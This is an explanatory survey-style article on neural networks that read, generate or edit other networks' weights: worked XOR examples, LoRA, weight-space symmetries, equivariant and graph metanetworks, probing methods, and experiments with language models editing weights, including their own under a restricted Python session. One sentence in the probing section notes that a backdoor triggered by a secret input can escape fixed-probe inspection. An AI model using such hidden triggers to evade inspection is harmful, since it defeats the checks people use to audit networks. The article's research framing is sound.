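# Neural networks that read, generate or modify other networks' weights

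## Weights, training, and networks that work on other networks

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A textbook example may have nine weights, while the strongest current language models have hundreds of billions or more. People almost never choose these values by hand. They write a training procedure that starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts all the weights at once until the outputs are good enough. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint.

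Most research has treated weights as the end product of training. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as public repositories filled up with trained networks, researchers also began to treat weights as data that another network can take as input or produce as output. Other researchers have used a small network to perform part of the training procedure, or used a trained network's weights as the starting point for a bigger one. In November 2026 two groups showed general-purpose language models editing weights directly. In all of this work, the target is the network whose weights something else examines, produces or changes.

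### A network small enough to compute by hand

A network is built from units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results along with one further weight (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. A layer between the network's inputs and its final output is a hidden layer, and its units are hidden units.

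Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR): the output should be 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit of the simplest kind cannot do this, which Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Two hidden units are enough, with these weights:

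- h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)
- h₂ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)
- y = ReLU(1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0)

Take the input (1, 1). The first hidden unit gives 1 + 1 = 2, the second gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0, as it should be. For the input (0, 0) the sum inside the second hidden unit is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. All four cases come out right:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
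| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Running an input through the layers in order is called a forward pass. The four numbers that connect the two inputs to the two hidden units form the hidden layer's weight matrix, a 2 by 2 grid with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. Computing the layer means multiplying the inputs by this matrix, adding the biases and applying ReLU. A forward pass through a large language model has more kinds of steps, but most of the arithmetic is still matrix multiplication.

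This network has only nine weights, so we can say what every part does. The first hidden unit counts the ones in the input. The second is above zero only when both inputs are 1, and the output unit uses it to cancel the count in that case. Understanding a network's weights means having an explanation like this, which someone else could check and use to predict the effect of a change. For instance, we can predict that changing the −2 to −1 will raise the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 1 and leave the other three rows alone, so the network would compute ordinary "or".

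The nine numbers are also the coordinates of a point in a nine-dimensional space, the weight space of this architecture. Different points can represent the same function. If the two hidden units swap places, their biases (0 and −1) and their outgoing weights (1 and −2) trade positions in the list, but every output stays the same. This is a nuisance for any network that takes weights as input.

### How training changes the weights

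Jurafsky and Martin chose the XOR weights by hand. For a network of useful size, nobody knows the right weights in advance, so training has to find them. Training needs a measure of how wrong the network currently is, a single number called the loss. One common loss is the squared difference between the output and the right answer.

Suppose the −2 in the XOR network starts out as −1. The input (1, 1) now gives 1 where the right answer is 0, so the loss on that input is 1. Raising the weight by 0.01, to −0.99, makes the output 1.01 and the loss about 1.02. The loss rose about twice as much as the weight, so the slope for this weight is 2. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for every weight in the network. Finding them by changing each weight separately would take a forward pass per weight. The backpropagation algorithm instead works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and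 gets all the slopes with a small multiple of the computation needed for one forward pass. This is a large part of why training networks with billions of weights is feasible.

A training step computes the loss on some examples, computes the gradient, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The optimizer is the rule that sets the size of each move. The simplest one multiplies the gradient by a small fixed number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the other eight weights held fixed, one step moves the weight from −1 to −1.2, which lowers the output for (1, 1) from 1 to 0.8 and the loss from 1 to 0.64. After ten steps the output is about 0.11. The weight is approaching −2, though none of these steps uses the fact that the second hidden unit detects a pair of ones.

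Real training is messier because all the weights move at once, and a change that helps on one example can hurt on another. Practical optimizers therefore do more than scale the gradient. Adam, a standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to choose a separate step size for each weight. Training with Adam therefore means storing three numbers for every weight being trained, the weight itself and its two averages. But Adam is still a fixed formula a few lines long, designed by people and applied in the same way to every weight in every network.

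### Transformers and LoRA adapters

Large language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a transformer as a stack of blocks (from 12 to 96 or more) that repeatedly updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each word or piece of a word in a text. Each attention head in a block moves information between positions, using its own small weight matrices to determine which earlier words matter for the current one and what to carry over from them. Most blocks also contain an MLP, a network of the same general shape as the XOR example, with two weight matrices and a much wider hidden layer.

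A matrix that maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million, and these models have many such matrices. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on new data, ordinarily changes all of these weights, so each customized version needs its own full-size copy. *LoRA* (2021) avoids this by freezing the original matrix W and training a small add-on, so that the layer uses W + BA in place of W. If A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, their product is a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but storing it takes only the 65,536 entries of A and B.

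*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights as r × (n_in + n_out), where r is the rank (the thin dimension, 8 here) and n_in and n_out are the input and output sizes. That comes to 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer than in the full matrix. For a square matrix, the reduction factor is the width divided by twice the rank, so it grows as models get wider.

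LoRA restricts how a layer's weights can change. A rank-8 change responds to at most eight independent directions in the layer's input and affects at most eight in its output. This seems to be enough for many purposes. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, LoRA can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000, and across four families of language model it performed on a par with full fine-tuning or better.

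Adapters matter here because they have far fewer weights to generate than a full model. A network that output all the weights of a large language model would need billions of outputs. An adapter on two matrices in each of 32 layers, at the sizes above, has about 4.2 million weights, which a network can plausibly produce in one go.

### Four operations on a target network

The simplest thing to do with a target network's weights is to read them and output some fact about the network. Researchers have trained special-purpose networks to do this, for example to predict how well a target performs. A general-purpose model can do some of it too. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and asked which game it had learned. Astra, which had no tools, correctly answered Breakout with 99%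 confidence. This is less surprising given that the network's input channels carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, also shows that a few lines of Python turn the first layer into a heatmap from which a person could guess most of the games.

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, or a change to them. Doc-to-LoRA, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) builds on and compares itself with, maps a text to a LoRA adapter in a single forward pass, with no training on that text. The aim, which *SHINE* (2026) states for a similar system, is for the language model with the adapter attached to answer questions about the text without having it in context. The computationally heavy step is training the hypernetwork beforehand on a large number of texts.

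The third operation is updating weights during training. Here a small network, called a learned optimizer, replaces a formula such as Adam for turning gradients into weight updates. In the XOR example, the slope was 2 and the simple rule turned it into a change of −0.2. A learned optimizer would take in that 2, perhaps with a record of earlier slopes, and output some other change, having learned from many previous training runs which changes tend to work well.

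Finally, a growth operator enlarges a trained network so that a bigger one need not start from random values. The XOR network shows how this can work. Add a third hidden unit that is an exact copy of h₁, and give each of the two copies an outgoing weight of 0.5 where h₁ used to have 1. The new network has 13 weights, and it produces the same four outputs as the old one. It can now train further from that point. (A practical rule also has to make the two copies slightly different. Identical units with identical connections get identical gradients, so they would stay copies forever and the extra unit would be wasted.)

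### Weights versus training code

All four operations act on the target's weights. A programmer, whether a person or an AI system, usually improves a network instead by fixing a bug in the training code, cleaning the data or trying a better architecture, and then running the training again. The programmer may understand the training process very well without ever looking at the weights, because the optimizer sets them all.

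Both routes can involve writing code, but they differ in whether that code produces a set of weight values or a new training run. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) separate the two unusually strictly. They gave an open language model with 27 billion weights a Python session in which it could inspect and overwrite its own weights, and the session blocked any call that computed a gradient or ran an optimizer. They note that earlier self-improvement methods for language models mostly rewrote prompts or the code around the model, left the change to an optimizer, or spent more computation on each answer. Of the first eight sessions that included a check on reserved practice problems, five ended with no edit. In the best session, the model's edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

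### Does improving weights require comprehending them?

Ordinary training shows that a machine can improve weights without understanding them, since gradient descent has no account of what any weight does. It is disputed whether machines can get beyond ordinary training without such understanding. If they can't, machines improving machines would also be subject to the complexity brake, the argument that each further advance in understanding an intricate system takes more effort than the last. Hypernetworks and learned optimizers look like evidence against the brake, because they output useful weights or updates without any explanation a person could check. Language models that edit weights are a less clear case, because they diagnose a problem before fixing it. When Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights, it traced a tendency to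 get stuck in loops to one direction that two layers were writing into the hidden state, and subtracted that direction by changing 0.016% of the weights. The score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. The edited model is also hundreds of times smaller than the strongest current ones, so the result doesn't show whether such edits would help at that scale.

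## Symmetry in weights and the networks built to respect it

Weights are awkward data because a weight's position in the list gives little information about its role. The top left pixel is the top left corner in every photograph, but the 500th weight of a network belongs to whichever hidden unit ended up in that slot, which depends on the random values that training started from. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting values, therefore have lists of weights that look unrelated, even if the networks behave almost identically.

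### Many lists for one function

The nine-weight XOR network shows the problem on a small scale. Write down the first hidden unit (two incoming weights, then its bias), the second hidden unit, and the output unit:

(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0)

Swapping the two hidden units, which leaves every output unchanged, turns this list into:

(1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 0, −2, 1, 0)

For the input (1, 1), the hidden units now give 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, and the output unit adds the same two products in a different order: −2·1 + 1·2 = 0.

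The two lists are about 4.5 apart in weight space. The network for ordinary "or", which has −1 in place of the −2, is only 1 away from the original. So a method that compares networks by the distance between their lists will rate the original XOR network as more similar to the "or" network than to the other XOR network. Averaging the two XOR lists also fails. Their midpoint has biases of −0.5 and outgoing weights of −0.5, so the sum inside its output unit is 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for the four inputs, and the ReLU in that unit turns all of these into 0.

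A hidden layer of n units has n! orderings (n × (n−1) × … × 1), which is 2 for two units and about 2.6 × 10³⁵ for 32. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so a network with two hidden layers of 32 units has about 7 × 10⁷⁰ lists of weights that compute the same function. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of a network with one hidden layer, and P is a matrix that reorders the hidden units, then W₂ ReLU(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) ReLU(PW₁x), because ReLU acts on each unit separately.

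ReLU units also have a scaling symmetry. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its value, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change. The second XOR unit could have incoming weights 2 and 2, bias −2 and outgoing weight −1, and for (1, 1) it would still contribute −2 to the output. Any positive factor works, so each hidden unit adds a continuous family of equivalent lists. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) combines the two symmetries in one formula. If Pₗ reorders layer l and Qₗ rescales it, the new weight matrix is PₗQₗWₗQₗ₋₁⁻¹Pₗ₋₁⁻¹ and the new bias is PₗQₗbₗ.

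### Invariance and equivariance

A network that takes another network's weights as input is often called a metanetwork. Let U be the target's weights, σ a reordering of its hidden units, σU the reordered weights, and f the metanetwork. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, define the two properties as follows:

- f is invariant if f(σU) = f(U) for every σ and U.
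- f is equivariant if f(σU) = σf(U) for every σ and U.

A metanetwork that predicts a target's accuracy needs to be invariant to the order of the target's hidden units, since reordering them doesn't change the accuracy. If it outputs an edit, it needs to be equivariant, so that reordering the units reorders the edit in the same way. For example, a metanetwork might turn an XOR network into "or" by adding 1 to the second hidden unit's outgoing weight. If the two hidden units are swapped, it has to add 1 to the first unit's outgoing weight instead. Changing the second one again would make the outgoing weights −2 and 2, and the network would output 0, 2, 2, 2 on the four inputs, which matches neither XOR nor "or".

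(Han and colleagues use "equivariance" for a different relation, in which a change to the weights changes the target's own output in a predictable way.)

### Augmentation and alignment

The simplest approach is to leave the metanetwork unchanged and augment its training data. Training presents each target network many times, with the hidden units in a new random order each time, so that the metanetwork might learn to ignore the order. It can cover only a tiny fraction of the 10⁷⁰ possible orderings.

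Alignment means reordering every target network's units to match a reference network before the metanetwork receives the weights. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, gave three algorithms for this. After alignment, the loss did not rise along the straight line in weight space between two ResNet image classifiers trained independently on CIFAR-10. Alignment thus fixed the kind of failure seen at the XOR midpoint, but in networks of realistic size. The paper also gives a counterexample to the idea that alignment always brings networks into one connected low-loss region.

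Aligning thousands of networks at once is harder than aligning two. Ainsworth and colleagues' method for many networks repeatedly aligns one of them to the average of the rest. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) instead merges networks in pairs over several rounds, because that average may itself be a poor network, for the same reason the XOR midpoint is. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (2023) trains a metanetwork that takes two weight lists and outputs the reordering that matches them. Alignment has stayed in use longest in weight generation, where the networks used to train some flow models are aligned first.

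### Layers that cannot tell one order from another

The other response is to build the metanetwork so that the symmetry holds whatever its own weights are. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, and Zhou and colleagues developed such architectures for fully connected target networks at about the same time.

The simplest case is a linear layer that maps the biases of n hidden units to n new numbers. An unrestricted layer has n² parameters. An equivariant one has only two, a₁ and a₂, and each output is a₁ times the corresponding input plus a₂ times the sum of all the inputs. With a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, the XOR biases (0, −1) become (−3, −5), and the swapped biases (−1, 0) become (−5, −3). The outputs swap too because the sum is the same in either order.

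The same reasoning covers weight matrices. Take a weight w on the connection from unit k to unit j. Write in(k) for the sum of the weights entering k, out(k) for the sum of those leaving it, and total(s) for the sum of the whole matrix s. Leaving out biases, Zhou and colleagues' layer computes

new w = d·w + b₁·out(k) + b₂·in(k) + c₁·in(j) + c₂·out(j) + Σₛ aₛ·total(s)

where d, b₁, b₂, c₁, c₂ and the aₛ are learned. For the −2 in the XOR network, the ingredients are −2 itself, 2 (entering the second hidden unit), −2 (leaving it), −1 (entering the output unit), and the matrix totals 4 and −1. Swapping the hidden units moves the −2 to another slot, and its ingredients go with it.

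Zhou and colleagues prove that every linear layer equivariant to this kind of reordering has this form. A metanetwork stacks such layers with a simple function like ReLU between them, and each slot can hold several numbers. To produce an invariant output, it finally sums over each matrix and passes the sums to an ordinary network.

The formula also treats input and output units as reorderable, which is wrong because their order matters (swapping a digit classifier's outputs for 3 and 7 would change its predictions). Zhou and colleagues compensate by adding position markers to the first and last layers. Navon and colleagues allow only hidden units to be reordered, which is exact but needs many more learned parameters when the target network has many inputs or outputs.

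Navon and colleagues tested this on implicit neural representations, tiny networks that each store one image by mapping pixel coordinates to brightness. They trained one for every image in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each from its own random start. Each target had two hidden layers of 32 units, for a total of 1,185 weights. They then trained a metanetwork on 55,000 targets to identify the digit or garment from the weights alone. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

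| Metanetwork | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on the flat list | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| The same, with random reorderings | 29.3% | 22.8% |
| The same, with targets aligned first | 59.0% | 47.8% |
| Equivariant layers | 85.7% | 67.1% |

The alignment figure may slightly understate how well alignment works, since it comes from the same many-network procedure that drew the later objection. The augmentation figure is harder to discount. Still, 85.7% is a modest score for MNIST. Zhou and colleagues reached 92.9% on their own set of MNIST targets, while in the same paper an ordinary small network trained on the digit images got 97.8%. Classifying the digits was harder from weights than from images, and equivariance recovered most of the lost accuracy.

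Equivariant layers also did better at producing weight edits. Navon and colleagues trained 5,000 classifiers of roughly 210,000 weights, each to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. For each classifier, a metanetwork produced a weight change in one forward pass, meant to adapt the classifier to rotated, noisy and recoloured images. Accuracy on those images was 60.9% with no change, 67.7% with a metanetwork that aligned its inputs and 71.4% with equivariant layers.

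### Treating the target as a graph

Navon and colleagues' layers fit one architecture, so a target with an extra hidden layer needs a new metanetwork, and a target with anything beyond plain layers needs a new derivation. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) extends the derivation to more general weight spaces. Lim, Maron and colleagues' *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) instead turns the target into a graph with a node for each unit, an extra node for each layer's biases, and an edge for each weight. The XOR network becomes a graph with seven nodes and nine edges.

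A graph neural network then runs over it in rounds. Each node and edge holds a short vector, its state, and an edge's first state comes from its weight. A simplified round goes like this:

1. Every edge computes a message from its own state and the states of the units at its ends.
2. Every node sums the messages arriving at it and uses the sum to update its state: hᵢ ← ψ(hᵢ, Σⱼ φ(eᵢⱼ, hⱼ)).
3. Every edge updates its state from the new states of its two ends.

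Here h is a node's state, e is an edge's state, and φ and ψ are small learned networks that every node and edge shares. The order of the units doesn't affect the result because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Because φ and ψ are shared, the same metanetwork can run on a target of any width or depth. After the last round, averaging the edge states gives one output for the whole target, and reading each edge's state gives a new value for each weight. Kofinas and colleagues (2024) developed a similar design called neural graphs.

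Lim and colleagues trained about 30,000 image classifiers of very different kinds, including small transformers, with 970 to 87,658 weights each. They then trained metanetworks to predict each classifier's test accuracy and scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With 15,000 training networks, the graph metanetwork scored 0.975, only slightly above the 0.957 of a non-equivariant network that read the weights as a flat list. With a tenth as many training networks, the scores were 0.918 and 0.810. On a second collection, made up only of convolutional networks, the metanetworks were trained on narrow networks and tested on wider ones, and the scores were 0.891 and 0.387. So a metanetwork can do well without built-in symmetry if it gets enough training examples that resemble the test networks. Building the symmetry in helps most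 when examples are scarce or the test networks differ from the training ones.

Lim and colleagues' design does not account for the scaling symmetry. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) adds it by restricting the message and update functions. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) instead relaxes equivariance, because exact equivariance limits what a metanetwork can express.

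### Transformers and larger targets

A transformer has more symmetries than a plain network. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom et al., 2026) lists them for a complete language model. MLP units can swap places, and so can the attention heads in a block. The entries of the hidden state can also be reordered if every block uses the same new order. The largest family of symmetries is inside each attention head, where the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse changes both matrices but not the head's output. LoRA adapters have the same symmetry, since BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A) for any invertible G.

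The earlier graph metanetworks of Lim et al. and Kofinas et al. represent attention partly incorrectly. They use one set of nodes for the query, key and value matrices of all heads, so their graphs allow swaps between heads that would change the network's function. Wolanowsky et al. built two corrected graphs. One respects all the symmetries on their list by putting the query-key product on the edges. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads, this product has 16 times as many entries as the query and key matrices together. The other graph keeps one edge per weight and respects only reorderings.

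They tested both on small language models:

- **Training data.** Given a model with 90,000 to 150,000 weights, the metanetwork estimated what shares of its training text came from Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. The mean absolute error was about 0.12 for both new graphs, 0.14 for the older graph and nearly 0.20 for flat-list networks.
- **Detecting fine-tuning.** Given a model with 3 to 5 million weights, the metanetwork judged whether it had been fine-tuned on Wikipedia with LoRA. The full-symmetry graph was right 86.1% of the time, the reordering-only graph 84.8% and the older graph 83.7%. The flat-list networks stayed at 50%, no better than a coin.

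Respecting reorderings accounts for most of the gain in both tests. Also respecting the far larger family of invertible matrices added nothing measurable in the first test and about one point in the second, so the graph that needs less compute looks like the better choice for bigger models.

Graph size is the harder problem, because a graph metanetwork processes every weight in every round. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, found that for a vision transformer with about 21 million weights, a second round didn't fit on a GPU with 64 GB of memory. They instead run one round on the full graph, then merge each attention head or layer into a single node and run the remaining rounds on the smaller graph, which has 123 edges instead of 19.8 million.

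They evaluated accuracy predictions with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the predicted ranking of the networks is exactly right. On the 21-million-weight transformers, the merged designs scored between 0.86 and 0.94. The ordinary graph metanetwork, which respects symmetry but used one round of messages that could carry information only between neighbouring layers, scored 0.80. This was lower than the 0.88 scored by a much older method that computes only simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and variance.

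The same metanetwork can also edit networks. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues deleted the smallest weights from image classifiers with about 11 million weights, then had the metanetwork adjust the rest in one pass to compensate. Ordinary fine-tuning took about 10 training steps to match the result when 80% of the weights remained, and about 200 when 20% remained. The metanetwork therefore reduces the training needed for each network, but it must first be trained on thousands of similar classifiers. The largest collection Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used has target networks of up to 86 million weights, and they say that targets with billions of weights still need better methods.

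One way to avoid the cost is to train the metanetwork on small targets and apply it to large ones. Networks of different widths can compute the same function. For instance, a unit can be replaced by two exact copies that split its outgoing weight. In *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) make the metanetwork invariant to such copying, mainly by averaging messages instead of summing them. In their best version, each weight also acts only by multiplying a unit's state, as it does in the target's own forward pass. Trained at one width, this version kept its performance on targets up to 42 times wider, but it worked well only when the targets' initial values and learning rates followed a scaling rule that makes wide and narrow networks train alike. With default settings, performance fell as width grew. The paper leaves transfer across depths for future work.

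### Where the knowledge comes from

The symmetries come from the architecture and are the same for every set of weights. The XOR network, the "or" network and a network of the same shape with random weights all have the same two orderings and the same scalings. An equivariant layer therefore contains no information about what any particular target network computes. People found these symmetries by reasoning about the architecture. Hecht-Nielsen described the reordering symmetry in 1990, and Wolanowsky and colleagues derived the transformer version component by component, with proofs. They note that their list is incomplete because it leaves out rescalings in the normalization layers.

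A metanetwork learns about its targets from examples, and in principle it could learn a great deal. Navon and colleagues proved that their architecture can approximate the target's forward pass, so a suitably trained metanetwork could effectively run the target on inputs it selects. But this proves only that such a metanetwork exists, and there is little sign that training finds it. Simple layer statistics come close to the best designs on several prediction tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which 5% of a network's weights to keep before the network had been trained. A version of their metanetwork that processed each weight separately did as well as the full one (42.6% accuracy after training the pruned networks, against 41.4%). The relations between weights clearly mattered when the task was to edit small image networks so that the digits they stored became thicker, where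 the version that processed weights separately made nearly three times the error of the full one. Even then, the metanetwork outputs only new weights, without a description of what any hidden unit does that a person could check.

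## Networks trained to read other networks' weights

The metanetworks described above that predict a target network's accuracy or training data read its weights with the target's symmetries built in. Researchers were training networks to read weights several years before those designs existed, and the early ones used almost no information about the target's wiring.

### Predicting accuracy from weight statistics

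Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, tried to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights, without running it on any images. They trained about 120,000 tiny classifiers, roughly 30,000 on each of four datasets, with randomly chosen optimizers, learning rates and other settings. All had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights. The model that read the weights was trained to predict each classifier's measured accuracy.

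Their best reader received only summary statistics of each layer's weights and biases. For each of the four layers, it got seven statistics for the weights (mean, variance, minimum, maximum and the three quartiles) and seven for the biases, 56 numbers in all. Decision trees trained on these numbers predicted accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10 with an R² of 0.984, compared with 0.970 for the same kind of trees given all 4,970 weights. The statistics avoid the ordering problem because they stay the same when a layer's units are reordered, but they lose the information about which unit connects to which. Later papers call this method StatNN and still use it as a baseline.

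The very high R² of 0.984 shows only a correlation. Many of the classifiers had failed to learn much, with accuracy close to chance. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 for every network in this failed group and above 0.1 for all the others. So part of the task was to recognize failed training runs, which are easy to identify from the weights.

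These marks carry over to other networks to some extent. Readers trained on one dataset's networks ranked another dataset's networks with Kendall's τ of 0.60 to 0.80. On 216 much larger ResNets, τ fell to between 0.28 and 0.59, and the predictions tracked training accuracy slightly better than test accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues also looked for a simple rule that a person could state but found no clear one.

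### Collections of networks as datasets

A model zoo is a collection of networks trained to serve as data. *Model Zoos* (2022) released 50,360 networks with more than 3.8 million saved states. Two networks that differ only in their random seed usually perform almost equally well, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a network that reads weights can score well by recognizing the settings they share. Unterthiner and colleagues suspected that this had inflated an earlier study's results, so they used one seed per configuration.

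A zoo also allows training without labels. In *Hyper-Representations* (2021), Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth trained an encoder that turns a network's weights into an embedding, a compact list of numbers. A simple predictor can then estimate a chosen property of the network from the embedding. The embeddings beat earlier methods at predicting training settings, test accuracy and the gap between training and test accuracy.

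Some later readers respect the target network's symmetries, some run the target, some specialize in fine-tuned copies of one model, and the most recent are language models.

### Running the target instead of inspecting it

Probing means feeding inputs to the target network and giving the reader network only the responses. This can work well even when weights are misleading to compare directly, as with the XOR and "or" networks. Given the input (1, 1), every XOR network outputs 0 and every "or" network outputs 1, however the hidden units are ordered or scaled, so this one input is enough to distinguish the two functions.

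An analyst can study a network by reading its weights or by running it on chosen inputs, called probes. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) compare this to the choice between inspecting the code of unknown software and running it. Their method, ProbeGen, learns the probes together with a classifier that interprets the responses. One small network generates all the probes, which limits overfitting. Probes learned separately reached 80.8% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 85.6% for random probes.

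The test used the image-storing networks that Navon and colleagues had built, where the reader has to name the digit or garment:

| Reader | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| Graph-based reader, no probes | 92.3% | 72.7% |
| Graph-based reader with 128 probes | 97.6% | 74.5% |
| ProbeGen with 128 probes | 98.4% | 87.7% |

These targets make probing easy. Running one at 128 points returns 128 pixels of its image, and the rest of the task is close to ordinary image recognition. Kahana and colleagues show the probed pixels, which make up less than 20% of each image, and a person can easily identify the digits from them.

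Running the target also combines all of its weights in the right order, which a reader of raw weights would have to learn to do from examples. On a collection of CIFAR-10 classifiers, ProbeGen ranked the networks by accuracy with a τ of 0.933, against 0.719 for StatNN. Much of ProbeGen's score came from how confident the targets were. A classifier given only the entropy of each response, which measures how evenly the target spreads its probability over the ten classes, reached 0.877.

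It is hard to say that ProbeGen reads weights, because it would work just as well on a network behind an API, whose users never see the weights. It can't provide information about a particular layer or propose an edit, and it needs the inputs and outputs to mean the same thing in every target network.

Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite Probes Suffice* that if a network has q parameters and smooth (analytic) activation functions such as tanh, its responses to almost any 2q + 1 probes determine its function completely. For a nine-weight network, 19 probes are enough. Their HiddenProbe method also records hidden-layer values, which greatly reduces the number of probes needed, and it outperformed earlier probing methods on their benchmarks.

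No finite set of output probes is enough to determine the function a ReLU network computes, because three hidden ReLU units can produce a narrow spike between any two probes and zero everywhere else. Similarly, a backdoor is a behaviour that a network shows only when a secret trigger appears in its input, so a reader that relies on a fixed set of probes can easily miss it.

### Probing one layer of a fine-tuned model

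Another group of methods, also called "probing", does read weights. ProbeX (Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) multiplies one layer's weight matrix W by a thin matrix U of learned vectors and gives the product WU to a classifier, without running the target network on any input. Different matrices can give the same WU, so *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) adds three more products, built from Wᵀ, WWᵀ and WᵀW.

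These methods apply to fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, and many public models are such copies. A copy's weight matrix is W = W_pre + Δ, where W_pre is the same for every copy, so only Δ can distinguish one copy from another. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts W_pre before multiplying, and the best version of its method also learns a better matrix to subtract.

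The benchmark task is to predict whether a given class of images was in a model's fine-tuning data. On supervised vision transformers, StatNN scored 52.4%, ProbeX 89.2%, the four-product method 92.4% and the best version from Shin and colleagues 96.5%. On DINO, the hardest of the four model families, StatNN scored 50.5% and the best version 79.1%. StatNN is almost useless on this task, although it predicts the accuracy of small networks in a model zoo nearly perfectly, so a reader's high score on one property is weak evidence of how much it can extract in general.

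Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, tested more directly whether a reader depends on the target's function or only on its weight statistics. The targets were 60,000 image classifiers, each with about 400,000 weights retrained to detect one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A transformer with 400 million weights read the retrained layers and named the right category 71.3% of the time. Atkinson then moved neurons to new positions without moving their connections to match, which ruins the target's behaviour but leaves its weight statistics nearly unchanged.

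The reader's accuracy stayed far above chance after Atkinson scrambled one layer, but it fell further with each additional layer. This result is between those expected from a reader that tracked behaviour, which would have dropped to chance, and one that used only statistics, which would have kept its score.

### Weight Oracles

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, used Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, as the reader. The target networks were one-block transformers with about 2,000 weights, excluding token embeddings, that assign a sequence of four tokens to one of ten classes.

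A language model normally turns each piece of text into a long vector. Here, a learned linear layer expands each row of a target network's weight matrix, typically 8 numbers, into a vector of 2,048 numbers and adds a tag that marks which matrix the row came from. The language model receives these vectors alongside a question in ordinary English. Training used a new target network at every step, so the model couldn't memorize any of them.

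The first task was to multiply a matrix by a vector and name the largest entry of the result. Accuracy stayed near 10%, the chance level, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%. Without the tags, accuracy never jumped because the model couldn't distinguish the matrix from the vector.

The next task was to compute a whole MLP block in one pass of the language model. The block turns a hidden state h into h + W₂·GELU(W₁h), where GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU. Accuracy stalled at 45%. Because the block only adds a correction to h, h by itself often already points to the right class, and a classifier that ignored W₁ and W₂ scored 45.1%. The language model had h in its input and could use it without processing the matrices, so its score was not evidence that it read the weights, even though it was more than four times the chance level. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight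 Readers* (2026) tests language models for this kind of shortcut by deleting the weights and leaving the rest of the input in place.

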